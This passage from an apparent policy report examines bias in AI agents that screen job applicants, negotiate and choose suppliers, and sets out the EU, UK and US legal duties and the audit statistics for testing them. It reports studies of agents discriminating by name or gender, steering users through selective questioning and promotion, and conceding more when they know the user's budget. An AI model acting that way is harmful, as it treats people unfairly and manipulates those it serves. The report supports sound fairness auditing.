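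The gender results are similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve newer models with results favoured women, by between 0.18 and 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap on race or gender. The newer models no longer show the old bias in this test, but many now have a bias in the opposite direction, which is also unfair.

These figures may not apply to an agent reading full applications. The models gave one-word answers to short, structured profiles, and Gao and colleagues turned off reasoning in the GPT-5 models. In a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks, more realistic hiring material produced gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates, and simple instructions to avoid bias did not remove these gaps.

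Results can also depend on what the model has to decide. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs, changing the signs of gender and ethnicity but keeping the work history, education and skills the same. Five older models, including GPT-4o-mini, estimated a salary for each version. All five gave the male versions a higher average salary, by 0.98% to 2.82%, whether the models played an ordinary recruiter or a senior personnel expert.

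Part of that gap came from the wording, since the male versions used words such as "decisive" and the female versions used words such as "empathetic". In a smaller test with 300 CVs and identical wording, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models playing the recruiter, but in only one of four playing the senior expert.

A hiring agent could invite men and women to interview at equal rates and still suggest lower pay for the women. The city would need to test each decision separately.

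### Using what the agent knows about its user

What an agent knows about its user can harm that user. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu, Sun and colleagues had agents bargain over real products such as cars and electronics. They told the buyer's agent to pay as little as possible and gave it one of five budgets, from 20% below the wholesale price to 20% above the retail price. Agents with large budgets gave in more readily, so their users got smaller discounts on the same goods.

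The researchers put the budget in the agent's instructions, so this is only indirect evidence about memory. A budget stored in memory could plausibly have the same effect and would carry over to later tasks. An agent might also remember that a hiring manager rejected two applicants with career breaks and treat this as the manager's preference. The city can reduce the risk by clearing the agent's memory between vacancies and withholding the maximum price when a lower limit would do.

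### Choosing a supplier

Several clinics could examine the new driver, and the best evidence on how an agent might choose between them comes from research on shopping. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in a mock online shop, with nearly 4,000 choices per model. The researchers randomly varied each product's position, price, ratings and labels, so those changes caused the differences they measured.

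A product's position on the page had a large effect on how often the agent chose it. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was second or third in the top row. Instructions to ignore position did little to reduce the bias, and it persisted when the agent received a plain text list instead of a web page.

Labels mattered too. The study's model of choice gives each label a coefficient β, and a product that the agent would otherwise choose with probability *p* is then chosen with probability:

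p′ = p × e^β / (1 − p + p × e^β)

The platform's "Overall Pick" label raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to 42.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash (β = 1.897), 24.3% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 19.9% with GPT-4.1. A "Sponsored" label lowered it from 10% to between 7.9% and 8.9%. Whoever runs the platform can therefore steer agents towards a seller.

In an updated poster on the same study, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues report that newer models still show position bias, though its effect differs between Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. Wadi and Ma found that position affected the final choice mainly when models used little reasoning. A setting with more reasoning, which costs more, may therefore be fairer to suppliers low on the list.

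#### Wording

Sellers can also influence a model through their own descriptions. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, showed models two products that were almost identical, except that one description included a phrase such as "Only a few left in stock". They then raised that product's price until the models chose it only half the time. The extra price measures how much the phrase is worth:

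PE = the smallest price increase *g* at which S(g) ≤ ½

where S(g) is the share of choices that go to the product with the phrase when it costs *g* more. At equal prices, six of the wordings won at least 95% of the time and so looked equally strong. Their price equivalents, however, ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. At the top of that range, a clinic charging €121 could compete equally with an identical one charging €100. The researchers collected 113,472 answers from seven models, including GPT-4o, but none of the models was acting as an agent.

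A model may also favour text written by a model. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI-AI Bias*, asked models to choose between two products, one described by a person and the other by a model. The two products were actually the same, so only the writing differed. In the final version, published in 2025, the models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time. The evidence of bias was weaker for scientific papers, because people in the 2024 version also preferred GPT-4's abstracts, by 60% to 32%, and the rest had no preference.

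Position bias can hide a model's preference for model-written text. Suppose a model picks the first option 80% of the time regardless of content, and in the remaining 20% of cases picks the model-written text 90% of the time. If each text comes first equally often, the model-written text is chosen only 58% of the time (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9).

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed 21,828 choices from the 2025 study to see whether models favour their own text or any model's. Models chose their own text only 1.9 points more often than their general preferences would predict, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The analysis would almost certainly have detected a difference of five points. Job applicants who use any good model might therefore have an advantage with many employers' models, while those who write without one might be at a disadvantage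 with all of them.

This experiment covered products, papers and films, so it does not show that for job applications. The reanalysis also used the original answers from models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, so it does not show whether current models have the same preference.

#### First offers

The strongest bias in *Magentic Marketplace* was towards the first offer received. Customers' agents accepted it 60% to 100% of the time and rarely accepted the third. GPT-4.1, the most balanced, accepted the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. Randomising the search results would not solve the problem, because most of the stronger models showed little bias towards businesses at the top of the list.

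Accepting a good first offer can be sensible if waiting would cause problems. But if the city's agent did this, it would choose a clinic with an automated reply over a better one whose receptionist answers the next morning. The city could set a deadline for offers and let the agent compare them only after it has passed.

Two papers from 2026 found related behaviour, though neither repeated the Microsoft test. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, the opening offer influenced agents on both sides of the market, including those that had no need to match it. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, an untrained selling agent pursued the buyer whose opening bid was slightly higher and ignored the other two, one of whom had a much larger budget. After training, the agent tested all three buyers before settling on one. This suggests that training can reduce the problem, but it is unclear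 how many commercial agents have been trained this way.

### Writing to and about people

A biased description can influence the next person who reads it. Keita and colleagues also asked their models to explain their recommendations. The explanations described women with more words about warmth and men with more words about ambition and competence. Most of this difference came from wording the researchers had put in the CVs, and changing only the name and pronouns rarely had a significant effect. An agent that summarises references could likewise pass on a former manager's stereotypes without adding any of its own.

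An agent's questions to people can also be biased. If it asks a driver about night shifts but never about part-time work, it may wrongly record that the driver wants a full-time job. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) studies how a shopping agent could steer people through its choice of questions, but tests this only on simulated users. It also describes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 real people, who chose sponsored e-books much more often when a chatbot actively promoted them than when they appeared in ordinary search results. But the promotion did not significantly reduce people's willingness to keep the book rather than take a dollar, so it is unclear whether the persuasion left them worse off.

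### Passing work to other agents

Much of the evidence suggests that having several agents check one another makes bias worse. *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (2026) found that groups of agents consistently amplified bias across many designs, even when each agent showed very little bias by itself. Later agents tended to accept and reinforce the earlier agents' judgements. *The Social Cost of Intelligence* (2025) tested groups of agents on three sets of questions about stereotypes. In the worst cases, bias spread to more than 80% of the agents and communication made stereotypes over three times as strong. More communication and competition between agents generally increased the bias.

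Even agents that never talk to each other can amplify a shared bias. Suppose three agents vote on two equally good candidates, a man and a woman, and each votes for the man 60% of the time. If they vote independently, the majority will choose him 64.8% of the time. With 11 such agents, it will choose him about 75% of the time.

Voting can also cancel out biases. If the three agents would choose the man 60%, 50% and 40% of the time, the majority will choose him half the time. But this depends on the agents having opposite biases, which a mixture of models may not have. Most of the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested favoured women, and Żatuchin found that different models favour the same kind of text.

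Some evidence suggests that a group of agents can reduce bias when one agent has the job of correcting it. *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a system in which specialised agents, such as one that converts dialect into standard language, reduced differences in how well the system answered speakers of different dialects. It also notes that few researchers have examined when groups amplify bias and when they suppress it.

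The city should therefore not assume that a second agent makes screening fairer. It could have the second agent judge the original applications without seeing the first agent's scores, then compare the results with those from a single agent. The evidence on both sides comes mainly from agents answering questions together, so a test on the city's own task would be more informative.

### When one side has the better agent

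A system can treat every group equally and still be unfair if some people have much better agents than others. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which 69 employees let agents buy and sell their belongings. The company ran four versions of the market at once, and in two of them each person had an equal chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

For the same item, an Opus agent earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer than a Haiku agent did, in markets where the median price was $12. One broken bicycle sold for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect, so people with Haiku could not make up the difference that way.

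They also did not seem to notice the disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. An organisation therefore cannot rely on complaints to reveal this kind of unfairness. The participants were volunteers from an AI company, and the goods changed hands only in a version where everyone had Opus, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere.

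The seller's agent may matter more than the buyer's. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, the average discount varied by only 2.6 percentage points across different buyers when GPT-3.5 was the seller, but by up to 14.9 points across different sellers when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. Weak buyers paid about 2% more than strong ones. This pattern would favour businesses, which can also afford to train agents for a particular market. In one example from *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, a seller agent captured 1.5% of the available gains from a sale before training and 84.7% after.

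People without any agent may do even worse, although most of the evidence is indirect. They would be slower to reply to agents that favour early offers, and models that read their writing may prefer text written by a model. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) adds that people's agents can differ in number as well as quality. One applicant's agents could send hundreds of tailored applications while another person writes three by hand.

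Agents could also reduce inequality. If good ones were widely available, they could compare prices, spot deceptive offers and negotiate for people who find these tasks difficult. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that agents could weaken online platforms' power over their users. It discusses proposals to give everyone a basic agent service, or to certify agents' abilities so that agents deal only with others of similar ability, but suggests that no solution will be easy.

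The city has a simpler problem when it books interviews. If it gives slots to whoever replies first, applicants with agents could take the convenient ones before anyone else has read the email. It could instead give everyone two days to state their preferences, by email or telephone, and then assign the slots by lottery.

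## Which fairness duties apply to an agent, and how is compliance tested?

A lottery would keep applicants with fast agents from taking all the convenient interview slots, but the city has no general legal duty to hold one. Discrimination law protects people from worse treatment because of traits such as sex, race, age or disability, and lacking an AI agent is not a protected trait. The city could still break the law by giving slots to whoever replies first. If older or disabled applicants are less likely to have an agent, that rule puts them at a disadvantage and the city has to justify it.

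The main discrimination laws long predate AI agents, but they apply to employers, landlords and sellers whether a person or a program does the work. The harder task is therefore to find out whether an agent has discriminated.

### Direct and indirect discrimination in the EU and UK

EU directives and the UK's Equality Act 2010 ban both direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected trait. For example, an agent might give the same application a lower score under a woman's name. Direct discrimination does not require intent, and an employer can rarely justify it, although the law allows more exceptions for age.

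Indirect discrimination happens when a neutral rule or practice puts people with a protected trait at a particular disadvantage. Such a rule is lawful only if it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The city could probably justify rejecting applicants for bus driver jobs who have no licence, but it would find it much harder to justify using an agent that marks applicants down for career breaks, which more women than men take.

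*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026), which audits Barcelona's public employment agency, notes that neither EU nor Spanish law sets a numerical threshold for indirect discrimination. In the EU and the UK, once an applicant shows facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none. An employer will struggle to do this without records of what its agent did.

Protection also depends on the setting. In employment, EU law covers all the main traits, but in the sale of goods and services it covers only race and sex. An agent that quotes older customers higher prices may therefore break UK or national law without breaking an EU directive.

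### The federal retreat in the United States

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans job discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, and other statutes cover age and disability. Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, describes two forms of discrimination under Title VII. Disparate treatment is intentional. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice harms a protected group more than others, and it can be unlawful without proof of intent. Intent is a hard test to apply to an agent's decisions because the employer may not know that the agent reacts to names.

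The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a case about an employer that required a school diploma or a test score unrelated to the work. Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991. An applicant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the applicant can win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

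Since 2025 the federal government has been abandoning this form of liability:

- **April 2025:** Executive Order 14281 made it federal policy to "eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts" as far as possible, as Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports.
- **September 2025:** The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination, announced that it would end disparate-impact investigations, according to a letter from Congressman Scott.
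- **December 2025:** The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.
- **June 2026:** The department told the EEOC that its guidelines on hiring tests are unconstitutional. Its opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), would presume that selection procedures are job-related.
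- **October 2026:** The EEOC sent its plan to withdraw the guidelines to the White House for review, as reported in Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

Those guidelines, from 1978, include the four-fifths guideline, under which a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is generally evidence of adverse impact. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC projected a final rule for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, but had not yet issued one. Other agencies could keep applying the guidelines.

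The statute has not changed, and applicants can still sue, as those in *Mobley v. Workday* have done. In a reply summarised by Husch Blackwell, former agency leaders argue that decades of Supreme Court decisions support disparate-impact claims and that the Justice Department relied on one judge's solo opinion. The courts will have to settle this. Employers still have a reason to keep the statistics, which can also help to prove disparate treatment, according to Ogletree Deakins.

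Correcting a disparity carries its own legal risk. An employer that lowers the pass mark for one race treats people differently by race. The Office of Legal Counsel regards even a neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. An employer takes less legal risk if it replaces a search tool because the tool misses licences at the end of a CV, since that fault also makes it overlook good drivers.

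### New York City's Local Law 144

Local Law 144, which New York City has enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace an employer's judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

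The auditor calculates selection-rate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law does not cover age or disability, and it sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.60 and keep using the tool. The employer may still face a claim under Title VII.

If a tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss disparities among the highest scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, so the published ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top ten, and eight of them are men, the ratio of women's to men's interview rates is 0.25.

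An agent could also do much of its work outside the audit. Galdón-Clavell notes that the law covers the automated tool but not the wider hiring process. The law protects people who have applied for a specific job, so it does not cover a search for candidates who never applied. An employer might also argue that the law does not cover the tool because recruiters give other information more weight.

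### Bias in the data, and data about bias

*Article 10* of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to examine the system's training, validation and test data for biases that could harm people's rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. These requirements, like the other rules for high-risk systems, do not apply yet.

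Article 10 suits a model trained for one task better than an agent built on another company's language model. The recruitment software firm has probably never seen that model's training data, and a slanted job advertisement could cause bias even if the data were perfect. But one phrase in the article fits agents well, because it singles out cases where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as happens when an agent saves its assessment of an applicant to memory.

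Testing for bias often requires sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, which European law normally forbids organisations to use. The 2026 amendment moved the exception for bias testing out of Article 10 and into the EU AI Act's *Article 4a*, which already applies. Providers of high-risk systems may use sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias, under six conditions:

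- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough;
- technical measures limit reuse and protect the data, including by replacing names with codes;
- only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it;
- no other party receives or sees the data;
- the organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends;
- its records explain why it needed the data.

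Deployers, and providers of systems that are not high-risk, may now use the exception too. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that deployers and systems outside the high-risk list can also cause bias. The *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, criticises the amendment for weakening or complicating the safeguards. The six conditions are essentially unchanged, so the greater danger is probably that many more organisations will now hold such data.

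Article 4a allows the city to test but doesn't require it to. The city should start with invented applications, because the first condition rules out using real sensitive data if synthetic data will do. It also can't send applicants' ethnicity to the software firm. Sex and age are not listed as sensitive data, so the city can compare men with women, or older with younger applicants, under the GDPR's ordinary rules.

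Those ordinary rules include a duty to use personal data fairly, which broadly means in ways people would reasonably expect and without unjustified harm to them. The duty protects everyone, including people who belong to no disadvantaged group. In *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a November report on online advertising, the UK's ICO found that agents create no new set of data protection requirements, but warned that they may infer things a person never disclosed and would not expect. For example, if a recruitment agent guesses from a gap in a CV that an applicant has been ill, that could be unfair in this sense even if the agent still invites them to interview.

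### Three measures

The **selection-rate ratio** compares results:

ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most successful group

If the city's agent invites 12% of men and 9% of women, the ratio is 0.75.

**Equal error rates** compare mistakes. For groups A and B, both of these must hold:

P(invited | qualified, A) = P(invited | qualified, B)

P(invited | not qualified, A) = P(invited | not qualified, B)

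The first condition alone is called equal opportunity. To check either condition, the city has to know who was qualified, but it never finds out how rejected applicants would have done. It could ask several recruiters to judge a sample of past applications independently, but their judgements may share the bias the city is looking for.

**Paired testing** changes only a protected trait and keeps the rest of the application the same. The flip rate is the share of *N* pairs in which the decision changes:

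flip rate = (1/N) × Σᵢ 1[dᵢ(A) ≠ dᵢ(B)]

Here dᵢ(A) is the decision on application *i* with the sign of group A, and the bracket equals 1 when the two decisions differ. The tester should also record which group benefits from each change, because the flip rate counts changes in both directions.

Testers need to choose the change in a counterfactual test carefully, because even a name can suggest social class as well as race. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) tests ethnicity by changing the name alone, and then by changing the name and adding cues in the person's language. For disability, it adds a neutral remark such as "uses a screen reader". More cues make the test more realistic but make it harder to tell which cue affected the result.

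Paired testing most closely matches direct discrimination, while the selection-rate ratio most closely matches indirect discrimination. An agent can pass one test and fail the other. For example, if a hiring agent ignores names but marks down career breaks, changing the name on an application won't change the decision, but fewer women will get an interview.

### Why an agent cannot satisfy them all

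Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to drive buses. Sixty of the men and 40 of the women have the right licence. The agent makes equally many mistakes with both groups, inviting 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 60 | 40 |
| Qualified and invited | 48 | 32 |
| Unqualified but invited | 8 | 12 |
| Total invited | 56 | 44 |
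| Share of those invited who are qualified | 86% | 73% |

The error rates are equal, but the selection-rate ratio is 0.79 (44/56), just under four-fifths. Invited women are also less likely to be qualified than invited men, so a recruiter who notices this may start to distrust the women on the shortlist.

The agent could invite 12 more women to equalise the selection rates, but then its error rates would differ between the groups. When the groups contain different shares of qualified people, it is mathematically impossible to equalise both unless the agent invites unqualified applicants as often as qualified ones, which would make it useless.

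The city therefore has to choose, partly based on why the groups differ. If the difference comes from a legal requirement such as a licence, there is a good reason to compare error rates. If "qualified" instead means that past managers liked similar people, equal error rates would only preserve the managers' preferences.

### Three passes that add up to a failure

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for various city jobs, and the agent screens them in three stages:

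| Stage | Men who pass | Women who pass | Ratio at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the application | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 460 of 1,000 (46%) | 0.92 |
| Assess written answers | 250 of 500 (50%) | 207 of 460 (45%) | 0.90 |
| Choose the shortlist | 100 of 250 (40%) | 77 of 207 (37.2%) | 0.93 |
| Whole process | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 77 of 1,000 (7.7%) | 0.77 |

Every stage passes the four-fifths guideline comfortably, but the whole process fails, because the ratios multiply (0.92 × 0.90 × 0.93 = 0.77).

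The result could cause difficulty in an American court, where an applicant normally has to identify the particular practice that caused the disparity. Under an exception in Title VII, the court may treat a decision process as one practice if its parts cannot be separated for analysis. An agent that reads, scores and asks questions in a single trajectory might well qualify.

A hiring process can also be unfair at one stage even when its overall results are balanced. Galdón-Clavell analysed about 497,000 records from an agency in Barcelona, where human analysts search for candidates on a commercial platform. Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, not a significant difference. But for full-time jobs, the agency shortlisted 9.00% of women and 11.87% of men, a ratio of 0.758. For part-time jobs, the ratio was 1.032. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the US Supreme Court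 held that a balanced final result does not excuse discrimination at an earlier stage.

Equal opportunity is harder to track across stages. Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017) proved in *Fair Pipelines* that its ratios also multiply, but only if the first stage selects for the same quality as the last. Suppose two groups each have 100 good drivers, of whom 80 in the first group and 50 in the second have well-written CVs. The agent passes 90% of the well-written CVs from each group and no others. If the next stage hires every good driver who reaches it, the company hires 72 from the first group and 45 from the second. The final ratio is 0.63, even though each stage is fair by its own standard.

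### Why sample size matters

The four-fifths ratio alone does not show whether a difference could be due to chance. Suppose 20 men and 20 women apply for a vacancy, and the city picks eight of them for interview by lottery. Only a four-four split passes, because five of one sex and three of the other gives a ratio of 0.60. This fair lottery would fail the test about 69% of the time.

Even the three-stage example is uncertain. With 100 men and 77 women on the shortlist, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.58 to 1.02, which includes 1, meaning no difference. With four times as many applicants and the same rates, the interval would run from about 0.67 to 0.89, which would be clear evidence of a real difference.

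In a large sample, a ratio can pass the guideline even when the gap is statistically significant. For the best-paid jobs in Barcelona, the ratio was 0.829, which passes, but a gap that size was very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.001). The city should report the ratio, the number of people and the confidence interval together. It should also combine similar vacancies, because one vacancy will rarely include enough people for a reliable test.

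The city can generate as many paired test cases as it can pay for. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) proposes that several auditors share their results, since a precise estimate needs many queries for each group. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) instead proposes choosing each new query to narrow the range between the upper and lower bounds on the disparity. Both methods are designed for querying a model, so they would need adapting for an agent that takes an hour to complete each task.

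### Auditing the trajectory

An agent may decide the same application differently from one run to the next. If it invites an applicant 80% of the time, two runs on the same file will disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). If the decision also differs 32% of the time when a man's name is swapped for a woman's, that is no evidence of bias. The tester has to run each version several times and compare the difference between names with the difference between repeats.

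In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) gave models the same profile under names from six groups and measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores. In an early draft, they interpreted this gap as substantial bias because it was about 2.4 times the difference between two repeats. But the range of six random scores is on average 2.25 times the difference between two, even if names have no effect, so the gap should be compared with the range of six repeats of the same file.

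They also tested whether any group did consistently worse. For each profile, they shuffled the group labels among the six scores, recalculated the group averages, and repeated this 10,000 times. If the real averages are further apart than almost all the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. After correction for the number of tests, 4 of 34 combinations of model, task and instructions showed such an effect. All four effects were small and occurred in hiring.

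Outcomes are only part of an audit. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) divides an agent's actions into reading, writing and communicating, which gives the city a useful list of things to compare between paired applicants:

| Kind of action | What to compare |
|---|---|
| Reading | Documents opened, searches made, outside sources checked |
| Writing | Scores, changes of status, notes saved to memory |
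| Communicating | Questions asked, tone and length of messages, time taken to reply |

If the agent asks men for a missing licence number but rejects women whose forms have the same gap, a count of final decisions would show the disparity but not its cause. Extra effort does not always help an applicant. The agent may run another search to find reasons to reject them, so someone has to read a sample of its trajectories.

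An agent's trajectory can reveal direct discrimination that older systems do not record. The Barcelona platform lets users filter candidates by sex and age, but the agency kept no record of when its analysts did so. If an agent used such a filter, its log of tool calls should include the call.

As with other tests, the city has to run the whole configured agent, not just its model. Zhao and Wei (2026) argue in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* that evaluation has to cover more as the system automates more. For example, a test on single CVs supports a claim about how the system judges CVs, but not about whether good candidates appear in the search results. Morla and colleagues' test has this limit. In one version the model could ask for more information, but no tool ever ran, so the test could not detect bias in search results.

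The city could begin with the four steps in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026): score the wording of the advertisement, test the model with different applicants, flag ratios below four-fifths, and write up the results for the AI Act. It would then add full test runs in a closed copy of its systems and repeat them after launch. In Barcelona, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to under 1.3 in 2022, so a single audit would have been misleading about the other years.

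*Monocultural Biases* (2026) warns that if many employers use models with similar biases, the same people may be rejected everywhere. Even a thorough audit of one agent can miss this, and the city can't measure it from its own records.

### Tasks with no clear outcome

Many tasks do not end in a yes or no. If a manager asks the agent to "keep good candidates interested", there is no selection rate to compare. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, turned everyday activities into choices between two reasonable actions, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. They had a model play 20 different people from each group and calculated:

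difference = highest group rate − lowest group rate

where the rate is the share of a group's 20 characters that chose a given action. The city could do the same with a choice such as telephoning a candidate or sending a standard email. If the agent telephones 14 of 20 men and 8 of 20 women, the difference is 0.30. With such small groups that could still be chance, so the city would need more runs.

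Alexander and colleagues found 506 significant differences, but they deliberately looked for them and sometimes rewrote a scenario up to three times until one appeared, so the number does not show how common bias is. Their model also role-played the people in the scenarios, whereas a real agent acts on people's behalf or takes actions that affect them.

An auditor still has to decide which differences matter. When 500 members of the public compared the cases, they gave more weight to high stakes or broad relevance than to the size of the difference. Some also accepted a biased result because it matched their own stereotypes. The city should ask the people affected, but it should not decide by vote whether a difference is acceptable.

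### Missing data about groups

An employer can't compare groups if it doesn't know who belongs to them. In the Barcelona data, 24% of records lacked gender. Suppose the city shortlists 10% each of 380 men, 380 women and 240 people of unknown gender. The ratio of women's to men's selection rates appears to be 1.00. If all 24 shortlisted people of unknown gender were men and the other 216 were women, the true ratio would be 0.42. Reporting this extreme case shows how much the result depends on guesses about the missing genders.

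The city could send applicants a voluntary questionnaire and store the answers where neither the agent nor the recruiters can see them. Guessing ethnicity from names is less reliable, and in the EU the guesses may also count as sensitive data. Paired tests don't require applicants' demographic data because the tester chooses the traits, but they can't show what happened to real applicants.

Official data on the race and sex of workers may become scarcer in the United States. In July 2026, the EEOC (2026) proposed ending the reports in which employers state the make-up of their workforce. These reports cover employees, not applicants, but without them some employers may stop recording race and sex at all.

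### An agent that takes sides

An agent that negotiates for one party is supposed to favour that party. The city's agent may try to agree a modest salary, as a human recruiter would. But it must not press women harder than men, because the city's interest in saving money is no defence to direct discrimination. A tester can keep the city's instructions the same, change only the candidate's name, and compare the final salaries over many runs.

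The agent's own user can also get worse service. Alexander and colleagues give the example of a travel agent that books a flight with two stops because of what it assumes the user can pay. To test for this, the provider should keep the request the same and change the user's profile. A difference in the bookings may be legitimate if the user asked for cheap flights, but not if the agent inferred a small budget from their name.

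The law gives the least protection when a private person's agent harms someone else. Data protection law does not apply to purely personal or household activities, and discrimination law mainly binds employers, landlords and businesses. If a family's agent is looking for a second-hand pram and ignores replies from sellers with foreign names, the sellers may have no claim against the family. The agent's provider could still detect this bias by running the same search with the sellers' names changed.

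## What must people be told, and can an agent's actions be explained?

A seller whose message the family's agent ignores will probably never learn that an agent read it. If the agent writes back, its provider has had a duty since August 2026 to make sure the seller knows they are dealing with AI. The law treats this duty separately from explaining a decision, telling a deployer how a system works, and keeping records. Different parties owe these duties, and they start on different dates:

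| Duty | Legal source | Who owes it to whom | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose that a person is dealing with AI | AI Act, Article 50(1) | Provider to anyone the system interacts with | 2 August 2026 |
| Tell deployers how the system works | AI Act, Article 13 | Provider of a high-risk system to its deployers | 2 December 2027 |
| Explain a decision | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Controller to the person concerned | 25 May 2018 |
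| Explain a decision | AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer of a high-risk system to the affected person | 2 August 2026 on paper, perhaps 2 December 2027 in practice |
| Keep records | AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Provider and deployer of a high-risk system | 2 December 2027 |

The 2027 dates apply to uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring. In the July 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the AI Act's Chapter III, which contain the rules on high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so its date did not change. But it gives rights only against users of high-risk systems, and the article that defines those systems was postponed. Until a court decides whether Article 86 can be used before that definition applies, a rejected applicant has a more secure claim under the GDPR.

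The amendment also moves the cut-off for exempting older systems to 2 December 2027, and one lawful sale before that date exempts later copies of an unchanged design. The city could therefore buy an agent in 2028 that lacks the logging described in Article 12, even with the 2030 deadline for public authorities. It should make logging a condition of the contract.

### Saying that it is an agent, and whose

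Article 50(1) covers AI systems that interact directly with people, whether or not they are high-risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) give the most detailed reading of it. An agent is covered if it can interact with the person instructing it, or with anyone else while it carries out the task. Providers often can't tell in advance whom an agent will meet, in which case they must design it to identify itself as AI whenever contact with a person is reasonably likely, even if that person represents a company.

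The Commission also expects an agent to disclose on whose behalf it acts. This goes further than Article 50(1), which requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI system. The guidelines are not binding, so a court could reject this extra requirement. The disclosure matters in cases like Scott Shambaugh's, because he already knew that an agent had written to him but did not know who was running it.

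It is doubtful whether the duty would have helped him, even if it had applied in February 2026. Private users are exempt from the deployer's duties, but providers must still meet theirs, including for open-source systems. However, the Commission excludes open-source components that are not AI systems in themselves, and OpenClaw's makers might argue that their software is only a component because it needs a separate language model to work.

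For the city, the duty to disclose depends on who sends each message. The agent's confirmations and reminders need a disclosure. A rejection needs one too, unless a recruiter has actually reviewed it properly and sent it; being able to step in is not enough. If the agent books a medical examination through the clinic's computer, with no person on the other side, Article 50(1) does not apply. An applicant's own agent is also covered, so it should say that it is an AI when it writes to the recruiter.

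The Commission gives an AI label at the top of an email as an example of good disclosure. The city's could be: "An AI agent wrote and sent this message for the city's recruitment office." Several common methods are not enough alone:

- a notice in the terms and conditions;
- hidden markings that only a computer can read;
- a vague word such as "assistant";
- a general notice that a website's services use AI;
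- a technical remark that a system uses language models.

One clear notice before the first exchange is usually enough. The agent must also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks or seems confused about it. Sensitive or long-running conversations may need reminders. An exception applies where the use of AI is obvious, but the Commission limits it to cases that leave almost no doubt. The exception may cover a trained recruiter using an internal assistant, but it will not cover applicants from the general public.

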